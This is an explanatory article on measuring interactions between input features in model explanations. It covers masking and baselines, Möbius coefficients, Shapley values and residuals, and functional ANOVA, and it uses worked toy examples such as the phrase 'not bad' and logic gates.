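# Attributing predictions to interactions between input features

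## What is an interaction between features, and how is it measured?

A machine-learning model turns an input into a number, such as the price of an insurance policy or a score for how positive a film review is. Feature attribution divides that number among the pieces of the input, called features, to show which ones the prediction depends on. A feature can be a word, a sentence, a patch of an image, a column of a table or a single DNA base. Two features interact when the effect of one on the output depends on the state of the other. For example, the word "bad" lowers the score of most reviews but helps raise it in the phrase "not bad". Interaction attribution gives scores to such pairs and to larger groups, as well as to single features.

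The idea is much older than machine learning. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, trace it to the farm experiments that John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert began at Rothamsted in 1843, which tested combinations of treatments. In the 1920s Ronald Fisher argued that only such designs could reveal interactions, and developed analysis of variance, which detects them from differences between group averages. Game theorists arrived at similar arithmetic by measuring what a coalition of players is worth beyond its members' separate contributions. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, turned the list of coalition values into a polynomial that is linear in each player's participation, and Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, gave axioms for the interaction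 inside a coalition of any size. Machine-learning researchers adopted both approaches after 2000, at first for logistic models, small neural networks and decision trees.

### Masking and the value function

To find out what a feature does, one removes it, which is called masking, and runs the model again. Most models cannot accept an input with a missing feature, so masking usually replaces the feature's value with one from a baseline, a reference input that represents "no information". *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020) lists several possible replacements, including a vector of zeros, a word from outside the model's vocabulary, and the feature's average over the training data.

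The value function v(S) is the model's output when the features in the set S keep their real values and the rest are masked. When S is empty, v(∅) is the output at the baseline, and when S contains every feature, v(S) is the ordinary prediction. With n features, there are 2ⁿ possible sets. The output must be a single number, so for a language model we have to choose which number to use. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, gave models multiple-choice questions and used the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of that answer. They masked words in the question and the options, but not in the surrounding prompt template.

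Take an invented sentiment model and the two-word review "not bad". Suppose the model gives these outputs:

| Words kept | Output v | Möbius coefficient a |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0 | 0 |
| not | −1 | −1 |
| bad | −2 | −2 |
| not, bad | +1 | +4 |

The last column needs two formulas.

### From pairs to larger sets

On its own, "not" changes the output by −1. With "bad" already there, it changes the output from −2 to +1, a change of +3. The gap between those two effects is 4, and this gap is the discrete derivative of the pair. For features i and j, with a set T of other features held in place, it is

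Δᵢⱼ v(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

For "not bad", T is empty and the sum is 1 + 1 + 2 + 0 = 4. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that a positive result means the presence of i raises the contribution of j in that context, and a negative result means the presence of i lowers that contribution. Geometrically, if the four outputs are plotted as heights above the corners of a rectangle, the discrete derivative is zero when all four points lie on a plane. Otherwise, its size measures how far the points depart from a plane.

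A pair's discrete derivative can change with the context T. In "not very bad", the derivative for "very" and "bad" is probably different when "not" is masked than when it is present. A pair in a long input therefore has many discrete derivatives, one for each context.

The Möbius coefficient settles the matter by taking the empty context, and it extends to a set of any size:

a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S.

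Here |S| is the number of features in S, also called the order of the interaction. The alternating signs subtract the contributions of smaller subsets. For three features, the formula takes v of the triple, subtracts v for each of the three pairs, adds back v for each single feature and subtracts v(∅). The result is the part of the output that appears only when all three features are present. Economists call this quantity the Harsanyi dividend. For a single prediction, it matches a term of functional ANOVA, a statistical method for splitting a function into parts.

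Adding the coefficients gives back the outputs:

v(T) = Σ a(S), summed over all subsets S of T.

For "not bad" the sum is 0 − 1 − 2 + 4 = +1. The −1 and −2 are main effects, which belong to one word each, and the +4 is the interaction effect of the pair. The pair's group total, which is the whole change in output that the two words cause, is +1 and is easily confused with the interaction effect.

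Qin and colleagues treat interactions as the inference patterns of a language model because the coefficients reproduce the model's output on every masked version of the input. But this reconstruction works for any function, including a table of random numbers. It replaces 2ⁿ outputs with 2ⁿ coefficients, which is more than a million of each for 20 words. It gives no evidence about how a model works unless most of the coefficients are close to zero.

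### The Shapley value

Many attribution methods start from the Shapley value, a rule from 1953 for dividing a game's winnings among its players. Features are added to the baseline one at a time, and each is credited with the change in output it causes. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all orderings. If "not" comes first, it gets −1 and "bad" gets +2. If "bad" comes first, it gets −2 and "not" gets +3. The averages are +1 for "not" and 0 for "bad". Giving each word its main effect plus half of the +4 interaction produces the same scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues explain that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the scores to sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Symmetry gives equal scores to features that play interchangeable roles. Linearity makes the scores for a sum of two functions equal to the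 sum of their scores, and the dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes the output. Tsai and colleagues note that when groups of features also receive scores, the natural extensions of these axioms no longer determine a single rule, and there are several competing interaction indices.

### The statistical definition

Statisticians also have a definition that makes no use of masking. In the version of Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, a function f contains an interaction among a set of features if it is impossible to write f as a sum of parts that each leave out one member of the set. For a function of two features, this means that no g and h exist with

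f(x₁, x₂) = g(x₂) + h(x₁).

The features x₁ and x₂ interact in the product x₁x₂ because it cannot be written as a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂. They also interact in sin(x₁ + x₂), even though they are only added inside the sine. In x₁x₂ + x₃, x₁ and x₂ interact with each other, but x₃ does not interact with either.

If f splits into one part that leaves out the first feature and another that leaves out the second, and masking uses a fixed baseline, then the discrete derivative is zero. Masking the first feature doesn't change the part that leaves it out, so that part cancels from the four-term sum, and the other part cancels for the same reason. With a fixed baseline, a nonzero discrete derivative therefore proves that the features interact. A zero does not rule out an interaction, because the features might interact in another context or at another input.

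If three features interact in this sense, so does every pair among them. If one pair did not interact, f would be a sum of two functions, each omitting a different member of that pair. Adding a third function equal to zero, which omits the remaining feature, would give such a sum for all three features, so they would not interact either.

Möbius coefficients have no such nesting. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) uses three-way XOR, a function of three binary inputs whose output is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, and replaces masked inputs with coin flips. The expected output is then still one half when one or two of the inputs are known, so every pair has a Möbius coefficient of zero and only the triple has a nonzero one. Each pair does interact by the statistical definition, because the other two inputs still form an XOR when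 the third is fixed. A search that measured only pairs in the empty context would therefore find no interactions in this function.

### One prediction or a whole dataset

An interaction can be measured for one prediction (local) or across a whole dataset (global). *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same calculation works for both, using a different v. For a local interaction, v(S) is the masked model's output at one input. For a global interaction, v(S) can be the variance of that output across the data, or the negative of the masked model's average loss.

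*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the change from local to global interaction with a toy model containing the term 3x₁x₂, where x₁ follows a standard normal distribution and x₂ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The local interaction is 3x₁x₂, which is positive for some inputs and negative for others, with an average of zero. The global interaction, measured by variance, is 9, which gives the strength of the interaction over the dataset but not its direction. Sign changes also occur in real models. In a model of medical insurance costs examined in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026), the interaction component of smoking changed sign at a body-mass index of 30.

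### Synergy and redundancy

A positive pair score is commonly read as synergy, where two features do more together than separately, and a negative one as redundancy, where each supplies what the other already provides. Logic gates with a baseline of zeros fit this reading well. For the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, an AND gate outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1, which gives a discrete derivative of +1. An OR gate outputs 0, 1, 1 and 1, which gives −1.

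This reading goes wrong when outputs are negative. Suppose "bad" and "awful" score −2 each and −3 together. The words overlap, yet the discrete derivative is −3 + 2 + 2 = +1. Tsang and colleagues use this pair of words to argue that a measure of non-additivity is a poor attribution to show a reader, and they report the group total instead, which is −3 here.

A minus sign can also come from two opposite kinds of logic, as Oh points out. The table works this out for two gates, with a fair coin flip in place of each masked input:

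| Inputs kept | OR gate, inputs 1 and 1 | AND gate, inputs 1 and 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| first | 1 | 1/2 |
| second | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 0 |
| discrete derivative | −1/4 | −1/4 |

In the OR gate, the second input makes the first unnecessary, while in the AND gate it switches the first off. Oh distinguishes the cases by checking how the remaining features move the output on their own. In the OR gate, they move it in the same direction as the first input would have (from 3/4 to 1), so Oh labels the first input "redundant". In the AND gate, they move it in the opposite direction (from 1/4 to 0), so the label is "gated". In tests with known logic, interaction values alone were never enough to distinguish the two cases, while the labels identified them about three times in four.

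Aghilar and colleagues conclude that a signed number is the wrong output for this purpose, and instead assign each feature separate amounts of unique, redundant and synergistic value. Their proof concerns XOR and similar functions, so it is narrower than the paper's title suggests, but the two gates above show the same problem with only two inputs.

### What the answer depends on

An interaction score depends on both the model and the choices made in measuring it. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) makes this point about attribution in general, sorting 26 methods by how they remove features, which model behaviour they analyse and how they summarise each feature's influence. The baseline, the masking method and the output scale can each make an interaction appear or disappear.

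The size of an interaction depends on the baseline. For example, the interaction in f = x₁x₂ at the input (2, 3) can be computed from four outputs: with both features at baseline, with only x₁ at its input value, with only x₂ at its input value, and with both at their input values. With a baseline of (0, 0), the outputs are 0, 0, 0 and 6, and the interaction is 6. With a baseline of (1, 1), they are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2, with the rest of the change counted as main effects. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that the meaning of zero in a table column can be arbitrary, and that attributions from an all-zeros baseline can then be counterintuitive.

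A similar problem arises with text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a diffusion language model, which is trained to fill in hidden words, so the token that marks a hidden word comes to represent "no information at this position". Autoregressive models, which produce text one token at a time, are not trained this way. A zero vector or a padding token is an unfamiliar input for them, and some of the measured interaction may be a reaction to that unfamiliar input.

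Even for the same model and input, the measured interactions depend on how features are masked. Masking can set features to a fixed baseline or replace them with values drawn from the data. Marginal masking averages over values drawn without regard to the features that stay, while conditional masking draws values that are plausible given those features. For three-way XOR at the input (1, 1, 1), the pair coefficients are zero when masked features are replaced with coin flips. When they are set to a baseline of zeros instead, each pair gets −2 and the triple gets +4.

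Conditional masking can find an interaction in a model that only adds its features. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and the input is (1, 1). When only one feature is kept, the expected value of the other is 0.9. The outputs with neither feature, each feature alone, and both features are therefore 0, 1.9, 1.9 and 2, which gives a discrete derivative of −1.8. This value reflects redundancy in the data that is absent from the model's formula. Marginal masking gives outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 2, and so finds no interaction. However, it can test the model on unrealistic inputs, such as an adult's height paired with an infant's weight. Which problem is worse depends on whether one wants to understand the model or the real-world setting it was built for.

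The output scale is the easiest of these decisions to overlook, but it can determine whether two features interact. Take the outputs 1, 2, 3 and 6 again. On the raw scale, the discrete derivative is 2, so the features interact. On the log scale, log 6 − log 2 − log 3 + log 1 = 0, so they do not. Medical statisticians often face this choice of scale. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines interaction between two treatments both as a difference and as a ratio. For these outputs, the difference is 2 and the ratio is 1, which means no interaction on the ratio scale. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, when both factors cause the outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other on at least one of the two scales.

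The same issue arises with classifiers, where interaction can be measured in log-odds or in probabilities. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes that a logistic model with no interaction term can still show interaction in its probabilities. If two features each add 2 to log-odds of 0, the four log-odds are 0, 2, 2 and 4, which is additive. The corresponding probabilities are about 0.50, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.98, with a discrete derivative of −0.28. This negative value looks like redundancy between the features, but it arises only because probabilities cannot exceed 1.

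In genetics, the choice of scale often determines whether an interaction is detected. Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, tested whether the effect of polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic effects, differs between men and women. For height, in about 300,000 people, the interaction was highly significant in centimetres (p = 2 × 10⁻²⁹) but not after a log transformation (p = 0.09). Across 32 traits, they found 188 significant interactions with sex, of which 23% disappeared on the log scale and 46% under some power transformation. Most of the interactions for testosterone remained.

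Some interactions remain under every rescaling that preserves the order of the outputs. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* gives the criterion from measurement theory that such a rescaling can remove an interaction if the lines on an interaction plot do not cross, but not if they do. The lines cross for "not bad". Adding "not" lowers the output from 0 to −1 when "bad" is masked and raises it from −2 to +1 when "bad" is present. Any increasing function of the output keeps the first change negative and the second positive, so the discrete derivative, which is the second change minus the first, stays positive.

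## What do explanations with one score per feature leave out?

Most attribution methods return one score per feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the main ones, such as SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a linear function to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input. If the model contains interactions, these methods have to drop them or merge them into the scores of single features, as the Shapley value does.

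### How the Shapley value divides an interaction

When features join the baseline in random order, the Möbius coefficient a(S) enters the output as the last member of S arrives, and the Shapley value credits all of it to that member. Each member of S is equally likely to come last, with probability 1/|S|, so each receives a(S)/|S| on average. The Shapley value of feature i is therefore

φᵢ = Σ a(S)/|S|, summed over all sets S that contain i.

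A feature's score is its main effect, plus half the coefficient of every pair it belongs to, a third of the coefficient of every triple, and so on. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) credits this formula to a 1963 paper by the economist John Harsanyi.

*Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) describes one alternative to the equal split, proportional Shapley values, which divide each coefficient among its features in proportion to the output each produces alone. In "not bad", the words alone give −1 and −2, so "not" would take a third of the +4 interaction and "bad" two thirds. Their scores would be 1/3 and 2/3, compared with +1 and 0 under the equal split. Both pairs add up to the output of +1, so efficiency doesn't determine which is right.

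### Different models with the same scores

Masking "bad" lowers the output from +1 to −1, and adding it to a blank review lowers the output by 2, but someone who saw only its score of 0 might expect the word to make no difference.

A second model, with no interaction at all, has exactly the same scores:

| | Model with interaction | Additive model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| output, both words masked | 0 | 0 |
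| output, only "not" kept | −1 | +1 |
| output, only "bad" kept | −2 | 0 |
| output, both words kept | +1 | +1 |
| Shapley value of "not" | +1 | +1 |
| Shapley value of "bad" | 0 | 0 |

In the additive model, "bad" really has no effect. These two models are among infinitely many that produce the same two scores. An interaction of any size c gives those scores when the main effects are 1 − c/2 for "not" and −c/2 for "bad".

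*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) describes an invented admissions model that computes g + d − 2gd, where g is −1 for men and +1 for everyone else, and d is +1 for one department and −1 for the other. The model admits anyone who scores above zero. A woman who applies to department +1 scores 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and is rejected, while a man who applies to the same department scores −1 + 1 + 2 = 2 and is admitted. If both features average zero in the data, the woman's gender and department each have a main effect of +1 and each receive half of the −2 interaction. Both Shapley values are therefore zero, although changing her gender alone would reverse the decision.

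With the baseline output set to zero, a value function on d features has 2ᵈ − 1 free numbers, as *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) notes, while an explanation with one score per feature has only d. Because the Shapley value is linear, value functions can differ in 2ᵈ − 1 − d independent directions, as many as there are possible interactions, without changing any score.

Replacing each feature's score with a curve can still hide interactions. A partial dependence curve plots the average output as one feature varies, which amounts to plotting that feature's main effect. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) tests such curves on data generated from x₁²x₂(1 + x₃), where 1 + x₃ averages zero. The curve for x₁ is flat at zero in theory and was nearly flat for every model fitted to the data, even though x₁ has a strong effect at most values of the other features.

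Plotting a feature's Shapley values against its input values at least shows that the scores leave something out. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) made this plot for age in a model that predicts income. People of the same age had different scores because each score included shares of age's interactions with that person's other features. Moving more of the interactions into separate terms reduced the scatter, and once interactions of every order had separate terms, the points for age formed a single curve.

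### Shapley residuals

Kumar and colleagues developed a measure of what the scores miss. They represent each set of features as a corner of a d-dimensional cube, where d is the number of features. An edge connects two sets that differ by one feature, and it is labeled with the change in output from adding that feature. If a feature does not interact with the others, all the edges that add it have the same value.

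The measure builds on *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (Stern and Tettenhorst, 2017), which splits v into d component functions, one per feature. The value of each component at the full input is that feature's Shapley value. The component for feature i is found by keeping v's changes on the edges that add i, setting all other edges to zero, and fitting a function on the corners whose edge changes are closest to these values by least squares. The Shapley residual of i is the list of differences that remain.

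For "not", the two edges that add the word have the values −1 and +3, and the other two have the value 0. The closest function is 0 with both words masked, 0 for "not", −1 for "bad" and +1 for both. Subtracting its edge differences leaves −1, +1, +1 and −1, so the residual has length 2. The residual for "bad" has the same length, and both residuals are zero in the additive model. With two features, the length is always half the size of the interaction.

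Groups of features also have residuals, which helps to identify which features interact with each other. If the features average zero, the functions x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃ both give every feature a Shapley value of 1 at the input (1, 1, 1). In the second function, x₂ and x₃ each have a nonzero residual, but their residual as a group is zero, so they interact only with each other.

Kumar and colleagues trained a small decision tree on a real dataset to predict whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour. For one reading, with a light level of 320 at hour 10, the light raised the predicted probability by 0.16 when the hour was unknown and lowered it by 0.24 when the hour was known. The Shapley value of light is the average of these two effects, −0.04, which looks negligible. Its large residual indicates that the small score comes from two large effects that nearly cancel.

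When features are correlated, conditional masking produces nonzero residuals even in a linear model, just as it produces nonzero discrete derivatives. Calculating exact residuals also requires the model's output for every subset of features, which limits the method to about 20 or 30 features. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) measured interactions between pairs of tokens in the older language models GPT-2 and BERT because exact residuals required too much computation. Pairs inside idioms such as "break a leg" often interacted more strongly than average. Later methods search directly for the largest interactions in inputs with hundreds of features.

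### Do negative interactions make scores too low?

In *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, Chang, Lee and Choi (2025) argue that requiring efficiency can be a mistake. They rewrite a feature's Shapley value as its effect on the baseline plus a weighted sum of its discrete derivatives with every other feature in every context, so negative derivatives lower the score. In economics, the Shapley value suits games where all these derivatives are zero or positive, because the players then gain by joining the full group. But a neural network uses all its features whether or not they duplicate each other.

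Their main example has eight features that are either present (1) or absent (0):

f = max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈).

When all the features are present, the output is 4 + 7 = 11. Feature 4 supplies the 4 and feature 8 supplies the 7, but feature 4 has the higher Shapley value, 3.25 compared with 2.5. This is because features 5, 6 and 7 can each supply 6 of the 7, so they share most of the credit for it with feature 8.

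The proposed alternative, Aggregated Positive Interactions, sets every negative derivative to zero before summing. Feature 8 then scores 7 and feature 4 scores 4. When no derivative is negative, the result equals the Shapley value.

Chang and colleagues tested the rule on an image classifier, with each image divided into 400 patches. They restored patches in order of score until the class probabilities nearly matched the originals. This took 203 patches on average with their rule, compared with 272 for KernelSHAP (a common way to estimate Shapley values) and 343 for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients on a path from the baseline. In other tests, KernelSHAP sometimes did better. In a negative film review, the new rule picked out the whole phrase "can hardly be taken seriously on any level", while the words with the highest Shapley values were only "hardly be".

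With this rule, however, the scores no longer divide up the output. In the example with eight features, they add up to 32, while the output is 11. The rule also breaks linearity, because opposite interactions in two functions cancel in the sum of the functions but not in the sum of their scores. It doesn't help with "not bad" either, where the only interaction is positive and the scores stay at +1 and 0. For the rejected woman in the admissions example, it gives gender and department +1 each and deletes the negative interaction that caused the rejection. Chang and colleagues themselves advise care where a fall in the output is meaningful, as in regression.

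Whether the original scores were too low is also debatable. Masking feature 8 lowers the output by only 1, because another feature supplies 6, while masking feature 4 lowers it by 3. The Shapley value ranks feature 4 higher because it averages over contexts, including those where feature 8 is nearly redundant. The new rule is better for finding features that could produce the output, but worse for predicting the effect of removing one.

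### Redundant, gated and reversed features

Oh's six labels show the redundancy. They depend on the feature's standalone effect, measured with everything else masked, and its effect in context, measured with everything else present. A feature is "inactive" if both effects are negligible and "standalone" if they are about equal. It is "reversed" if they have opposite signs and "amplified" if the effect in context is larger. If the context weakens the effect, the feature is "redundant" or "gated", the two labels that distinguished the OR gate from the AND gate.

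The labels distinguish the two models of "not bad". In the model with the interaction, "not" has an effect of −1 alone and +3 in context, while "bad" has an effect of −2 alone and +2 in context, so both words are labeled "reversed". In the additive model, "not" is labeled "standalone" and "bad" is labeled "inactive".

Oh trained random forests on four real datasets and compared features whose Shapley values had the same sign and differed by at most 10%. Between 45% and 57% of these pairs, depending on the dataset, had different labels. In two wines, for example, alcohol had Shapley values of 0.170 and 0.175, but it acted alone in one and was amplified by the context in the other. A classifier that guessed the label from the Shapley value was right 37% of the time, less often than always guessing the most common label (47%).

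In the tests with known logic, the method recognised amplified, reversed and standalone features at least 97% of the time, far more often than redundant and gated ones. The user must choose a threshold below which an effect counts as negligible. On fitted models, the labels agreed with those for the true function 95% of the time at the default threshold, but only 60% to 70% of the time at a threshold ten times smaller. A label describes a feature's relation to all the others together, so it does not identify which of them the feature interacts with. Oh has not tested whether the labels help people. The same labels can also be computed about as accurately from Shapley interaction scores.

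### When single scores are enough

Explanations with one score per feature are short and quick to compute. Twenty features have 20 scores but 190 pairs, and Oh computed exact Shapley values for tree-based models in about half a second or less per prediction. For additive models, these explanations also leave nothing out. If f is a sum of one-feature functions, marginal masking gives each feature a Shapley value equal to its own function at the input minus that function's average. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that this holds even when the features are strongly correlated. The score is then the feature's effect whatever values the other features take.

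Even an additive model's scores can be hard to use because they may be unstable, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. If the model's function for blood pressure rises and falls sharply, the score at 121 may be very different from the score at 120. They propose publishing each explanation with information about its stability and instructions for reading it.

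Many models are far from additive. Across six datasets and six types of model, Oh attributes 42% to 79% of the explained effect to interactions. These shares are too large to ignore, although the measure overstates them because positive and negative interactions cannot cancel in it, while standalone effects can.

Single scores are adequate for dividing a predicted insurance charge among its causes if the reader accepts splitting interactions equally as a convention. Using a score to predict what happens when a feature changes requires knowing that the feature acts on its own. One check is to compare the feature's effect alone with its effect in context, which takes only two extra model runs per feature with a fixed baseline. As with a discrete derivative, a difference between the two effects proves that there is an interaction, but agreement does not rule one out. For example, with an input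 of all ones and a baseline of zeros, the two effects agree for all four features of the function (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ − x₄), and each feature has a Shapley value of zero, although the function contains four pair interactions.

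## How does splitting a function into parts connect the methods?

Two attribution methods can give the same feature different scores for two reasons. They may disagree about the size of each main effect and interaction, or they may agree on the sizes and divide the interactions differently. Functional ANOVA separates these questions. It writes a function of d features as

f(x) = f_∅ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …,

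with one part for each of the 2ᵈ sets of features. Wassily Hoeffding introduced this decomposition in 1948 for independent features, and Charles Stone extended it to dependent ones in 1994. Giles Hooker used it in 2004 to test learned functions for interactions, and in 2007 gave the version for dependent features on which much current work builds.

### The parts and their variances

Let F_S(x) be the average output when the features in S keep their values at x and the others vary as they do in the data. The part for S is whatever this average adds to the parts for smaller sets:

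f_S(x) = F_S(x) − Σ f_T(x), summed over all sets T strictly contained in S.

The calculation starts from the constant f_∅, the average output over all the data. A feature's main effect is the average with that feature known, minus the constant. A pair's part is the average with both features known, minus the constant and both main effects. At a single input, F_S(x) is the value function v(S), so f_S(x) is the Möbius coefficient a(S) for that prediction. The ANOVA part f_S is a function that gives this coefficient for every input.

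When the features are independent, averaging f_S over any one of its features gives zero, whatever values its other features have. This property, for which *Structured Neural Chaos* (2026) gives the exact condition, makes any two different parts orthogonal, meaning their product averages to zero over the data. One of the two parts must contain a feature that the other lacks, and averaging over that feature first makes the product zero.

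Because orthogonal parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the output. Sobol indices are sums of these variances, usually given as shares of the total. The closed index of a set S adds the variances of all parts that use only features in S. The total index adds those of all parts that use at least one feature in S, and Hooker's superset measure adds those of all parts that use every feature in S. For a single feature, the closed index counts only the main effect, while the total index also counts every interaction the feature takes part in, so the difference between them is the variance due to those interactions.

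### The product of two features

The interaction in f = x₁x₂ depends on the baseline, as shown earlier, and it also changes when averages over the data replace the baseline. At the input (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the pair receives the full output of 1. If the features are instead averaged over the data, and they are independent with means of 0.5, the average output is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with neither feature known, 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 with one known, and 1 with both known. Each main effect is therefore 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Subtracting the average output and both main effects from the full output leaves 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the pair.

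| Part at the input (1, 1) | Baseline (0, 0) | Independent features, mean 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| constant | 0 | 0.25 |
| main effect of x₁ | 0 | 0.25 |
| main effect of x₂ | 0 | 0.25 |
| pair | 1 | 0.25 |

In general, the pair's part is (x₁ − m₁)(x₂ − m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are the means or the baseline values.

Gevaert and Saeys (2024) note in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* that under marginal masking, which averages over the data, each part is the average of its values for fixed baselines drawn from the data. If each feature is a fair coin flip between 0 and 1, there are four equally likely baselines. The pair's part is 1 for the baseline (0, 0) and 0 for the other three, so the average is 0.25.

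With the same coin flips, the two main effects and the interaction each have a variance of 1/16, out of a total of 3/16. Each feature has a closed Sobol index of 1/3 and a total index of 2/3. If the coins take the values −1 and +1 instead, both means are zero, so the main effects disappear and the interaction accounts for all the variance. The share of variance that comes from interactions therefore depends on both the model and the dataset.

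Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, found the same freedom in models that sum main effects and interactions. Moving effects between the two need not change any prediction, so models that seem to contradict each other may be the same function. To fix this, they count as interaction only the variance that no smaller set of features can represent.

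### Three choices behind an explanation

Gevaert and Saeys, as well as Fumagalli and colleagues, use these decompositions to sort attribution methods. The methods differ in how they remove features, how much of each interaction they include in a score, and whether they explain a prediction, the variance of the output or the model's loss.

How a method removes features determines the parts. Gevaert and Saeys prove that every way of writing functions as sums of parts corresponds to some way of removing features. Their framework also covers methods designed without game theory in mind, such as LIME on tabular data. LIME on images can fall outside it, because the features are image segments, whose number varies between images. Removing a feature can also mean training a new model without it, but the result then describes the learning algorithm rather than one particular model.

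For the second choice, Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three levels. A pure effect leaves out interactions with other features, a partial effect includes a share of them, and a full effect includes them whole. They illustrate this with

f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃,

where the features are independent and average zero, so that each term is one ANOVA part. At the input (1, 1, 1), the pure effect of x₁ is 1. Its partial effect, the Shapley value, is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.83, and its full effect is 3. All three numbers are correct, and they differ only because of the two interactions.

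The table places some common methods in this scheme. Occlusion replaces a feature with a baseline value and measures the change in the prediction. Permutation importance shuffles one column of the data and measures the increase in loss. SAGE computes Shapley values for the loss.

| Method | How it removes features | Interactions with other features | What it explains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partial dependence | marginal | none | prediction |
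| Marginal SHAP | marginal | equal shares | prediction |
| Conditional SHAP | conditional | equal shares | prediction |
| Occlusion | baseline | all | prediction |
| Faith-Shap, for groups | baseline | shares of larger groups | prediction |
| Closed Sobol index | marginal, assuming independence | none | variance |
| Total Sobol index | marginal, assuming independence | all | variance |
| Permutation importance | marginal | all | loss |
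| SAGE | conditional in theory, marginal in practice | equal shares | loss |

Interaction indices such as Faith-Shap treat groups of features the same way the Shapley value treats single features. They differ from each other in how much of a larger interaction they assign to each smaller group.

Comparing levels can reveal interactions. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", which scored 0.81 against a baseline of 0.54. On its own, "but" lowered the score, yet its partial and full effects were positive because, according to the pair scores, it interacts positively with both "bad" and "enjoyable".

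Fumagalli and colleagues also examined a model of California house prices. Median income had almost no main effect on the variance of the predictions but a strong full effect, largely because of its interactions with latitude and longitude. Latitude and longitude had a negative pair coefficient, which they interpreted as redundancy. If the features were independent, that coefficient would be the variance of the pair's part and could not be negative. The negative sign must therefore come from the dependence between the two coordinates in the data, so we can infer little from it alone about how the model combines them.

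### Interactions created by correlation

The earlier example of f = x₁ + x₂ extends to any correlation r between two standard normal features (with mean 0 and variance 1). Marginal masking again leaves nothing for the pair. Under conditional masking, knowing x₁ changes the expected value of x₂ from 0 to rx₁. The average outputs with one feature known are then (1 + r)x₁ and (1 + r)x₂, and the pair's part is

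x₁ + x₂ − (1 + r)x₁ − (1 + r)x₂ = −r(x₁ + x₂).

This formula gives the −1.8 found earlier for a correlation of 0.9 at the input (1, 1). Each main effect already includes what one feature reveals about the other, and the pair's part subtracts the amount counted twice.

Gevaert and Saeys give the extreme example of f = x₁ with a second feature, x₂, that always equals x₁. Conditional masking splits this function into x₁, x₂ and an interaction of −x₁, although x₁ alone is enough. They call a decomposition minimal if it never contains such unnecessary parts. For the usual linear ways of removing features, they prove that a decomposition is minimal exactly when removing a feature the function ignores, along with any others, never changes the result. Conditional masking does not meet this condition because an ignored feature can still carry information about the others.

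In an experiment by Fumagalli and colleagues, three features affected the output, a fourth did not, and all four had correlations of 0.9 with each other. Under conditional masking, the irrelevant feature had as large a pure effect as the other three. All the full effects were small, because the remaining features carried most of the information about whichever one was missing.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a fault. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. Conditional Shapley values also gave credit to body-mass index, which the model did not use. This misdescribes the model, since changing a person's body-mass index cannot change the prediction. But a model that excludes a sensitive feature can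 still depend on it through correlated features, and conditional scores can expose this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also find such substitutes.

The main objection to marginal masking is still that it creates unrealistic inputs. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots these inputs for two correlated features, and some lie well outside the training data, where the model has to extrapolate. An interaction measured there may be a real property of the function but never affect the prediction for a realistic input. Conditional masking avoids unrealistic inputs but requires estimating how each set of features depends on the rest, which *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) describes as difficult when there are many features.

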